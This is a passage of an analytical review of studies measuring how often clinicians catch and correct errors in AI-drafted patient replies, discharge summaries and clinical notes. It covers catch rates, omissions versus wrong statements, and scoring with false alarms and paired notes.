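Some evidence from real clinics comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare*. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the model's responses to clinicians, or 7.8%. They judged that the clinician had fully adopted the advice in 25 of these cases, partly adopted it in 42 and not acted on it in 48. The advice was therefore adopted at least partly in 58% of cases, close to the two thirds of errors that went uncorrected in the simulation. This similarity makes it less likely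 that physicians miss errors only when the patients are imaginary.

The comparison is limited because inattention has different effects in the two tasks. A harmful recommendation has no effect if the clinician pays no attention to it, but a clinician who overlooks an error in a drafted reply sends it to the patient. With the same level of attention, clinicians would probably let more errors through in drafting.

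In the simulation, 4 of every 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If serious errors are rarer in practice, physicians have less reason to stay alert, and the real catch rate could be lower than one in three. The simulation therefore probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors, but it likely also overstates how many errors reach patients. At least 54 of the 360 replies (15%) went out with a planted error, and that figure depends directly on how many errors the researchers planted.

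### An earlier study of GPT-4 replies

In 2023, before the simulation, a team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston studied how a draft changes what physicians write. *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) describes the study, which had no planted errors. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each in their own words, then edited the drafts until they were fit to send. They also rated the drafts, giving 156 ratings.

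In 11 of the ratings (7.1%), the physician thought the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or failed to convey it, as did the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in the later simulation. The physicians judged the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and acceptable to send unedited in 58.3%, according to Medical Xpress' *Research identifies pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*.

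These ratings are of drafts before editing, so they don't measure how often clinicians catch errors. Like the UC Davis physicians' ratings of their own notes, they also leave out any danger the rater overlooked.

The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the physicians' edited versions of those drafts 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education for the patient or an instruction to come in. The mix of content in the edited replies differed clearly from that in the physicians' own replies (p < 0.0001) but not detectably from that in the drafts (p = 0.81). The high p-value doesn't prove that the edited replies and the drafts had the same mix, and the test compared overall totals, not individual replies. But given the large gap in length, it is hard to doubt that the edited replies were generally closer to the drafts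 than to what the physicians wrote themselves.

The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the clinician would do next. They gave more education and self-care advice. If the edited replies kept this balance, some patients would have received a longer, more informative message with a weaker instruction to seek care.

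The order of the tasks makes the finding stronger. The physicians had answered these messages themselves before seeing the drafts, so they already had their own views, which should have pulled the edited replies towards their first answers. At work, clinicians often see the draft before forming a view.

Chen and colleagues read the result as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. They suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment when they were only supposed to borrow its wording. But the physicians may also have kept the extra material because they thought it was good. The study did not tell them that a machine had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they believed a human had. Automation bias can't explain why they kept the text in those cases, but anchoring can.

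Physicians also agreed more with each other when they had drafts. When two of them answered the same message unaided, the content of their replies agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). With drafts, kappa rose to 0.52. This consistency helps when the draft is right, but two physicians who start from the same wrong draft are likely to make the same mistake. Unaided replies vary so much that researchers who use them as a control arm in future studies would have to decide in advance what each reply must contain, or they would count differences in style as errors.

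### Studies since the simulation

No one appears to have published another planted-error test of clinicians reviewing patient messages. Researchers have studied AI-drafted replies intensively, but mostly with other measures. The measures in the 35 studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, all from 2023 to 2025, included quality ratings, rates of use, message length and edit distance (how much text the clinician changed). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a newer, larger study, in which a Dartmouth team analyzed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, using a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones. Such a comparison can show where a draft differs from what a physician would write, but not whether a physician reviewing the draft would notice the difference.

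The drafts have probably improved since GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality. Replies from two systems that the institution managed itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the replies from these two systems to take less effort to edit. Neither rating measures safety, which Cao and colleagues say they did not establish.

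## Errors followed from the draft to the signed document

The catch rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation depended on which four errors the researchers planted. Researchers can instead identify the errors a model made in real drafts and check whether each one remains after a clinician signs.

### Comparing the draft with the final document

The method has four steps:

1. The hospital saves each draft before anyone edits it.
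2. Auditors compare the draft with the source record and mark every error. They should do this before they see the final document, because the clinician's edits would lead them to the errors that the clinician noticed.
3. The auditors look for each marked error in the final document. If it is gone, it counts as caught. If it is still there, it is a surviving error.
4. They check any text that the clinician added, changed or deleted for new errors.

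Together these steps supply the three quantities in the formula for surviving errors: the errors per draft, the catch rate, and the errors that editing introduces. The draft-to-final method also shows how often a model makes each kind of mistake, which planted errors can't. The clinicians can be doing their ordinary work, on their own patients and in their usual time.

Researchers need to mark the errors in a draft to measure how many clinicians catch, because clinicians can edit for other reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet lists, moving a patient's social history to another section and cutting duplicated text. The clinicians also changed names and medication dosages, but the researchers could say only that some of these changes may reflect errors in the drafts.

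Even with marked errors, an apparent "catch" may be accidental, because a clinician who deletes a wordy paragraph also removes any mistake in it, noticed or not. An auditor may also count a true statement as a new error if the clinician added it from memory and the source record doesn't contain it.

The method's main weakness is that it leaves out every error the auditors miss. In a hypothetical set of drafts with 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, clinicians correct 54 of the obvious errors and eight of the subtle ones, a true catch rate of 62%. The auditors find all the obvious errors but only ten of the subtle ones, of which the clinicians corrected two. The measured catch rate is therefore 56 out of 70, or 80%. It excludes the other 30 subtle errors, 24 of which are still in the signed documents.

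Having two auditors work separately gives some idea of how much they miss. If one of them finds *a* errors that the other missed, the other finds *b* that the first missed, and both find *m*, then:

errors missed by both ≈ a × b / m

The formula assumes that an error one auditor missed is no harder for the other to find. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, had two people mark errors in 33 notes. They found 329 errors, of which both people marked 171 and only one marked the other 158. If those 158 were split evenly, the formula gives 79 × 79 / 171, or about 36 errors that neither found, and any other split gives fewer.

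That would be a tenth of all the errors, but the true share is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for another. However, 126 of the 158 errors that only one person marked were minor changes to ordinary English words, so the annotators may have missed fewer of the errors that matter to patients.

### Dictated notes before language models

Zhou and colleagues studied speech recognition, which doctors used for dictation long before language models could write notes. An earlier study had found errors in 71% of dictated notes and critical errors in 15%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Researchers can't tell from a single count per note how many errors a reviewer removed, so Zhou and colleagues counted errors at three stages.

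Researchers studied 217 notes that 144 physicians in two US health systems had dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording, playing it repeatedly at different speeds and using the chart to settle inaudible details such as a medication order. They then compared all three versions of each note with that transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's interpretation and so affect the patient's future care.

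| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

In their review of AI scribes, O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It did in this study, but most of the reduction came from the transcriptionists, who cut clinically significant errors from 468 to 41 (91%). The physicians then cut them from 41 to 21 (49%, 95% confidence interval 34% to 64%). Counting errors of every kind, the physicians removed only 29% of what the transcriptionists had left. These are net reductions, since a reviewer can also add mistakes.

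The physicians' step is the closer match to reviewing an AI draft, because the AI workflows described earlier have no transcriptionist. In the 2018 study, transcriptionists and physicians together removed nearly all significant errors, so a hospital without transcriptionists can't assume that its doctors alone would remove as many.

The 49% is also an uncertain estimate for AI drafts. It may be too low, because the transcriptionists had presumably removed the easiest errors and left the physicians with the difficult ones. But there are two reasons to think physicians would do worse with text from a language model.

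Speech-recognition errors are often easy to see. In the 2018 study, "lamotrigine therapy" became "layman will try therapy", and a patient who had been driving a Camry was "driving an Academy". *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019) explains that the software can only produce words in its dictionary, so its mistakes are correctly spelled words that don't fit.

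Some of these words make the sentence meaningless, such as "no facial Miami" for "no facial hypomimia" (reduced facial expression). Others look wrong only to a reader who remembers the rest of the note. One note contained "She is on lasix" (a water pill), which makes sense by itself, but the patient had bipolar disorder and the doctor had said "lithium".

Language models write fluent sentences, so their errors tend to resemble the Lasix example. The dictated notes suggest that such errors can get past several people. One doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a normal-looking order for regular doses. The words were still missing after both the transcriptionist and the physician had reviewed the note.

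The second reason is that a doctor who dictates has already composed the note. Reviewing it means checking whether the software transcribed the words correctly, and the doctor may notice a sentence they never said. A language model selects the content as well as the wording, so the reviewer also has to judge whether those selections were right.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

A 2026 randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department tracked errors from AI drafts into signed records. The figures below come from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a short article about the trial's preprint.

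The researchers randomly divided 153 children who were being discharged from the department into two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them and a doctor checked the drafts. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-assisted ones, so it left out nearly a quarter of those randomized.

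On the main question, families did not understand the discharge information better. The two groups' scores for understanding that matched the record differed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

The trial's evidence on review comes only from the AI group, where doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) before signing. Yesil reports catch rates for two kinds of error, unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations. For example, "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease, or for multiple sclerosis, so a model that spells out the wrong one changes a fact from the source record.

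The table adds a combined rate and 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method as for the simulated inbox.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Wrong abbreviation expansion | 22 | 6 | 27% | 13% to 48% |
| Both kinds together | 44 | 24 | 55% | 40% to 68% |

The intervals for the two kinds of error don't overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. As with the simulated inbox, though, the intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the errors are independent. The model may have expanded the same abbreviation wrongly in several drafts, or one hurried doctor may have signed several of them.

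The combined rate of 55% depends on the model having made equal numbers of the two errors. If the model had made three unsupported additions for every wrong expansion, and doctors had caught each kind at the same rate as before, they would have caught 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 27%, or 68% of the errors. With the proportions reversed, they would have caught 41%. Two hospitals with equally careful doctors could therefore report very different catch rates because they use different models.

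The AI drafts averaged 0.76 errors each (44 in total), and the signed documents averaged 0.34 (the 20 that remained). The second figure excludes any errors that the doctors introduced, that the auditors missed, or that were of a kind not counted. Neither figure includes omissions, the most common error in most human audits of visit notes.

Doctors edited 83% of the drafts but corrected 55% of these errors. Yesil concludes from this that counts of edits can't establish safety and that hospitals should compare unedited drafts with final records. The published totals don't show how many of the 20 remaining errors were in the ten drafts that nobody edited. Reminding doctors to read every draft might help if most were in those ten, but if most were in edited drafts, doctors left them in even though they had worked on the text.

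Yesil's main finding is that doctors missed errors, but no discrepancy in the final physician-facing records was rated as seriously consequential in either group. These findings are compatible if the surviving errors were mostly minor, such as a wrong expansion that the next doctor would recognize as a mistake.

The trial found no serious discrepancies in its 58 AI-assisted records, out of 117 records in total, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 58 records would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. The result also covers only records written for physicians, not text written for families. The trial took place at a single hospital and did not measure the children's health afterwards.

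### When editing makes a draft worse

A reviewer can also create a new omission by deleting something correct and useful from the draft. An audit that only checks whether the draft's errors remain in the signed document would not detect it.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of such losses at a large hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without help. After a one-hour break, they edited drafts of notes for the same cases, in random order. The drafts came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's notes. Three other emergency physicians then rated all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. PHI Digital Healthcare, a company that had paid personal fees to one of the authors, helped fund the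 study.

| Average rating | Written without a draft | Unedited AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The physicians made the drafts more concise but less complete. Completeness fell by 0.11, equivalent to one note in nine losing a full point. Some of that trade may have been sensible, since the ratings for clinical utility hardly changed. But for patients who had seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones.

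The lower correctness rating is harder to explain as a trade-off, because cutting true statements doesn't make the rest less true. Either the physicians introduced mistakes, or the raters lowered the correctness scores because of omissions.

These losses are small and somewhat uncertain. The raters saw each of the 50 drafts six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and might have learned to recognize them. When the researchers used only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts but did not differ significantly in completeness or correctness. That analysis had far fewer ratings, so it could easily have missed a small loss. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness, with a reliability of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect.

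The study makes it difficult to assume that review never makes a draft worse, but it doesn't support dropping the review. Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found one invented passage, which described a splint and a wound dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, all except the least experienced. An error like this barely changes ratings averaged over 50 cases, though it could matter a great deal to the patient. Because the catch rate of five out of six comes from a single error, it can't be applied to others.

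The check of the drafts also found six omissions. The researchers compared these with notes that the physicians had written without a draft, and found that 21 of 36 (58%) left out the same item. They take this to mean that the items were not very important, but it could also mean that busy emergency physicians often leave out the same useful facts as the model. Either way, a physician who wouldn't have written the item is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

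The physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note. But they had already written up the same patient earlier that day, which a doctor checking a draft at work would not have done.

### Summaries of longer hospital stays

An emergency visit lasts hours and its chart is short enough for one person to check, but a hospital-course summary covers several days. In a New York study by Small and colleagues, ten residents had three minutes to improve each summary. Across 100 stays, they changed an average of 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The researchers take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI summaries were better to begin with.

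Senior physicians then made 200 pairwise comparisons of the edited versions. They judged the AI-drafted versions more complete, but more often preferred the physician-drafted versions for freedom from false statements. On that measure, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the physician-drafted version in 52 (slightly in 43 of these), and preferred the AI-drafted version in 19. They attributed many of the false statements in the AI-drafted versions to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

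A resident may therefore edit less because the text is good, or because its mistakes are hard to spot in three minutes. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility and call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors than they do now.

The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it measured how much text the residents changed, not which errors they removed. To do that, auditors would have had to mark the false statements in all 200 original summaries and check which ones remained in the signed versions.

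Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received AI-written summaries of their patients' stays by email every morning for ten weeks in 2025. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* explains that the tool drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the remaining notes in order, tagging each new statement with its source. A final step checks for claims that the notes don't support.

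Physicians used text from the tool in 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm.

Physicians noticed these errors in drafts, just as UC Davis physicians noticed the errors they reported in their visit notes. The feedback doesn't show how many errors remained in the signed summaries. The study's paper, quoted by TechTarget, states that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review", which was bound to be true because the researchers knew about them only from physicians who had identified them. The 25 omissions exclude any that everybody overlooked.

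The physicians' ratings of harm may not be reliable either. One physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the treatment course was complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor taking over could have misunderstood why the patient was taking the oral drug. Two independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk.

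The same physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers think revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. If so, how easy the work felt to the physicians is a poor guide to how thoroughly they checked the drafts.

April Liang, a physician and co-author of the paper, told Stanford University that the summaries helped most with complex patients whom she met shortly before they went home. One summary highlighted a patient's anemia, which was not central to the stay but was something the patient's regular doctor needed to know about. Liang said she had not been fully aware of such details. The draft was valuable to her because it contained facts she didn't know, but a physician can't check such facts from memory. She would have had to go back to the chart, and a physician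 who does that for every unfamiliar statement loses some of the few minutes the tool saves.

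## Which kinds of error reviewers catch

Liang could have looked up the anemia because the summary mentioned it. If the summary had left it out, she would have had no reason in the text to check the chart. This is why people often claim that reviewers find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements. That may well be true, but few researchers have tested the same reviewers on both.

### The work behind each check

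To catch an omission, reviewers start from the source record and judge whether each fact matters and whether the draft mentions it anywhere. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, worked with a set of hospital records that averaged 115 sentences, which a model had condensed to about 17. A reviewer checking whether the record supports the summary would need about 17 searches, one for each summary sentence. To check for omissions, the reviewer would have to decide whether each of the 115 record sentences matters, then look through the summary for every one that does.

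Reviewers can sometimes catch an error without checking the source record, because the error may contradict the rest of the draft or something any doctor knows.

### Errors that show in the text itself

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) tested how well doctors find errors without a source record. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, assembled 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error: a wrong diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or infecting organism. Most were cases from medical exam questions with a right or wrong answer written in. Another 488 were real hospital notes, and medical students planted errors in half of them.

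Two doctors judged whether each of 569 texts from the test set contained an error. One was right 79.6% of the time and the other 71.6%. Calling every text faulty would have been right about 51% of the time. The first doctor caught between 72% and 83% of each kind of error. The second caught between 69% and 82% of most kinds, but only 43% of errors that named the wrong organism, a figure based on at most 18 texts.

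These numbers also give a rough estimate of the doctors' false alarm rates. If the texts they judged had the same mix of correct and incorrect texts as the full test set, the first doctor caught about 81% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the correct texts. The second caught about 71% of the errors and flagged about 28% of the correct texts.

The doctors also had to name the faulty sentence. On the real hospital notes, the first doctor gave the right verdict for 76% of notes, but both the right verdict and the right sentence for only 42%. In about a third of these notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong place. This may be because each error the students made had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a doctor could notice the contradiction but pick the wrong statement as the error. In practice, that doctor might change the true statement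 and leave the false one in.

The second doctor did much better on this, with 77% and 71%. In a study that recorded only whether a reviewer flagged a note, the two doctors would have looked about equal on the hospital notes.

The errors in MEDEC include no omissions, and none came from a model drafting a note. Its results apply best to wrong statements that don't fit the rest of the case. A doctor in this test would have no way to tell that a draft had changed a dose from one plausible value to another.

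In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), twelve radiologists of different seniority looked for errors in 100 Chinese-language emergency reports. Half of the reports were correct, and the other half contained 64 planted errors, including omitted words or phrases. A report might read "fracture" instead of "no fracture", or mention a finding in the main text but not in the conclusion. A careful reader could often find such errors without seeing the scan.

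The twelve radiologists in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the census of three scribes, caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with an average of 61.8%. The abstract by Shen and colleagues gives lower figures for residents, who caught 25% and 50% of "critical omissions". The two sets of figures may count different groups of errors. Residents also caught only 33% of the "other errors", which include wrong dates and units, so missing words were not clearly harder for them to catch than wrong ones.

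The study is limited evidence about omissions in AI drafts, because some of the errors it counts as omissions change what the text says. When a missing word makes a report say "fracture" where there is none, the reader sees a false statement. The dictated order for oxycodone that lost the words "as needed" was the same type of error.

### Facts missing from a summary

Bedi and colleagues tested a harder version of the task. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed a language model's summaries of simulated visits and real hospital stays. In 38 of the reviews, they worked without software help. They had the full source text and were told to highlight important content missing from the summary, then edit the summary.

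The three clinicians highlighted an average of 50.4% of the omissions (95% confidence interval 41% to 60%). Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the average depends heavily on who took part. Without the clinician who highlighted 20%, it would have been about two thirds.

The 50.4% also depends on the list of omissions, which OpenAI's GPT-5 drew up using a human-written summary as its guide to what was important. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15.2% of these were on the list. They may have marked far too much, or the list may have left out things that mattered.

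A separate exercise makes it less likely that the list was the main problem. Two clinicians went through 31 of the visits and hospital stays one sentence at a time, judging whether each source sentence was important and whether the summary covered it. Bedi and colleagues compared their omissions with GPT-5's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

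When two clinicians had to rule on every sentence, their agreement with GPT-5 was 0.80 for hospital stays and 0.66 for visits, only slightly below their agreement with each other (0.85 and 0.72). Clinicians who had to search for the gaps themselves came much less close to GPT-5's list, with a catch rate of 50.4% and 15.2% of highlights correct, an F1 of about 0.23. The sentence-by-sentence exercise used a small sample and perhaps different people, but the comparison suggests that finding gaps is harder than judging sentences.

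Judging which omissions matter is also difficult. For *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on software that looks for omissions, two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71. If they accepted about equal numbers, each accepted about 106, and so left out a third of the omissions the other accepted, despite having looked at every candidate. Finding half of the omissions therefore looks less alarming when compared with 67% than with 100%.

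Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound. Most clinicians at work probably do find fewer omissions, because those in the study knew they were looking for omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document, while the emergency physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the study counts an omission as missed if a clinician notices it and decides it doesn't matter but GPT-5's judgment differs.

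Reviewers might also notice many unsupported additions but leave them in the draft because they consider them insignificant. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and intended every one to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who read the reports graded 71% of the hallucinations they found as insignificant. An audit would count any such statements left in a draft as errors the reviewer failed to catch, even if the reviewer had noticed them.

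### Are omissions harder for people?

O'Kane and colleagues write in their review of scribe studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, but they don't report how often reviewers catch each kind of error. Two of the four references they cite for this claim are also their sources for how often drafts contain omissions and hallucinations. Frequent omissions in drafts don't show that reviewers are bad at noticing them.

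Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox provides the most direct comparison of omissions and factual errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Two of the four faulty drafts seem to count as factual errors, one for a misspelled drug name and one for outdated vaccine advice. The other two, about a blood clot and ketoacidosis, seem to count as omissions because they didn't tell the patient to get urgent care.

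With two errors of each kind and 20 physicians, there were 40 chances to catch each kind. If the true catch rate was about 30% for both, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.20

The results are compatible with omissions being anywhere from 20 percentage points harder to catch than factual errors to 20 points easier. The real uncertainty is larger, because two examples can't represent all omissions.

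In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians working without help highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. These rates are close, but they measure different things. One of the clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch, which removes unsupported sentences whether or not anyone has noticed them. The instructions also directed attention to omissions, so clinicians who are simply reading a draft before signing it may find far fewer than half of them.

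Neither comparison found that omissions are harder to catch, though they may be. The largest measured gap is between two kinds of wrong statement. Doctors in the pediatric emergency trial removed 82% of the unsupported additions but corrected only 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Whether an error is an omission or a wrong statement may therefore matter less than what would alert a reader to it.

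That would also reconcile the simulated inbox with the review. Physicians in the simulation saw the draft next to the patient's message, which described the symptoms. The difficulty was making the diagnosis. Anyone who recognized ketoacidosis would see that the reply lacked a warning, and anyone who didn't would also have missed a wrong statement about the child's illness. But when a scribe leaves a patient's dizziness out of a visit note, the doctor can notice only by remembering it or by checking the transcript, which the doctor doesn't have to open.

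On this account, omissions are about as easy to catch as wrong statements when the reminder is in front of the reviewer, and harder when the reviewer has to look for it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A good test would use the same fact in every version of a note. One version could omit the patient's penicillin allergy, another could change it to a sulfa allergy, and a third, for a patient with no allergies, could invent one. Similar reviewers would get equal time with each version, and the researchers would vary the length of the source record.

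Making the version with the omission takes care because notes repeat facts. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in their test notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. They then tried to remove a fact completely from a note 126 times, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. In most of the failures, some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

Partial omissions are a problem for patients as well as for researchers. If a note leaves an allergy off the allergy list but mentions it in the plan, the next doctor may read only the list and miss the allergy. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice partial omissions. They released 500 pairs of notes with and without errors, including partial omissions, but tested only software on them, not clinicians.

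### Why false alarms have to count

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate from the same reviewers under the same conditions, because a reviewer who marks every sentence as wrong will catch every error. Fox and colleagues give an example from software. One common method of checking notes for completeness would flag 98.7% of notes that had no planted error if it were used to flag any note with a gap.

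People can keep false alarms low. The four radiologists in *RadMatch* read 16 reports with no planted errors, two readers to each report. In those 32 readings they marked only three errors and considered none of them significant. They marked more when reports contained planted errors, averaging 1.3 errors per reading for reports with one or two and 4.2 for reports with five to seven, so the low count wasn't simply due to a reluctance to mark errors.

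Most of the other human baselines are less complete. The catch rates from the simulated inbox have no accompanying false-alarm rate. For the clinicians who looked for omissions, the available figure is that 85% of their highlights matched nothing on GPT-5's list. That is a share of their highlights, not of the correct passages they read. The two can differ widely, since a reviewer can make 28 wrong highlights in a source of several hundred sentences and still leave most of the irrelevant sentences unmarked.

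The F1 score accounts for false alarms, but a careless reviewer can still get a respectable-looking score. Suppose a test has 100 notes with an error and 100 without. A reviewer who flags every note without reading any of them catches all 100 faulty notes and raises 100 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 200 / (200 + 0 + 100), or 0.67.

### Scoring a note with its corrected twin

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, avoid this problem by scoring notes in pairs. The two notes in a pair differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. The reviewer judges each note separately and gets credit only for both flagging the faulty note and passing the correct one. Zhang and Beheshti call the share of pairs judged correctly the both-correct rate.

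The table applies the method to two invented reviewers, one suspicious and one cautious, who each judge 100 pairs.

| Faulty note | Corrected twin | Suspicious reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed (both correct) | 32 | 38 |
| Flagged | Flagged | 48 | 2 |
| Passed | Passed | 8 | 57 |
| Passed | Flagged | 12 | 3 |

The suspicious reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors (32 + 48) but also flags 60 of the corrected notes (48 + 12). The cautious reviewer catches only 40 errors and flags five corrected notes. The suspicious reviewer has twice the catch rate and a higher F1 score (0.67 versus 0.55), but judges fewer pairs correctly because they flag both the wrong note and the corrected one in 48 pairs.

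When each faulty note is paired with its corrected version, flagging every note gets no pairs right, and neither does passing every note. Guessing at random gets 25% of pairs right, since both guesses must be correct. The share of pairs judged correctly can't exceed either the share of faulty notes flagged or the share of corrected notes passed. Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 language models of up to 70 billion parameters on sets of this kind, and 13 did worse than random guessing despite moderate F1 scores.

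Ben Abacha and colleagues did not score their two doctors this way, but the estimates above allow a rough calculation. If a doctor's success on one note of a pair didn't affect the chance of success on the other, the both-correct rate would be the catch rate times the share of correct notes passed. That gives about 63% (0.81 × 0.78) for the first doctor and about 51% (0.71 × 0.72) for the second, both well above the 25% expected from guessing.

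Fox and colleagues use a looser rule for software that scores each note. The software gets a pair right if it scores the faulty note lower than its twin, so random guessing would be right half the time. This can reveal a slight ability to tell the notes apart, but software could get every pair right and still rate all the notes as good enough to sign. The stricter rule is closer to the decision clinicians face at work, because they see one draft and have no twin to compare it with.

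Paired scoring is harder to use with people than with software because people remember the first version they read. A doctor who has just read about a patient's penicillin allergy will notice when the same case appears with a sulfa allergy. Researchers would need to separate the two readings by weeks and have the doctor read many other notes in between.

The method also gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight, though their consequences can be very different. Missing a tenfold overdose could kill a patient, while a false alarm about the dose might take a minute to check against the chart. A hospital might therefore prefer the suspicious reviewer to the cautious one, provided the suspicious reviewer looks things up before changing them. If the reviewer changes the text on suspicion alone, many of those 60 false alarms could become new errors in signed notes.

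## How case complexity, fluent drafts and rare errors affect detection

The same clinician may question one draft and approve the next, so the catch rate depends on the work as well as the reviewer. Common explanations for missed errors are complex cases, fluent drafts, and long runs of error-free drafts. Researchers have rarely varied any of these deliberately while clinicians reviewed drafts, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks, especially diagnosis.

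### Long records and difficult medicine

A case can be complex because the source record is long, or because recognizing the error takes clinical knowledge. Suppose a draft gives a patient's old dose of a blood thinner, and the new dose appears only once in three weeks of hospital notes. A medical student with enough time could catch that error. In the ketoacidosis case in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, the patient's message was short, but the physician had to know what the symptoms meant to catch the error.

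Catching the four planted errors in that simulation required very different amounts of medical knowledge. A physician needs little more than attention to notice a misspelled drug name, but has to make a diagnosis to see that a reply has overlooked ketoacidosis, an emergency. But 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). These similar miss rates suggest that medical difficulty was not the main reason physicians missed the errors.

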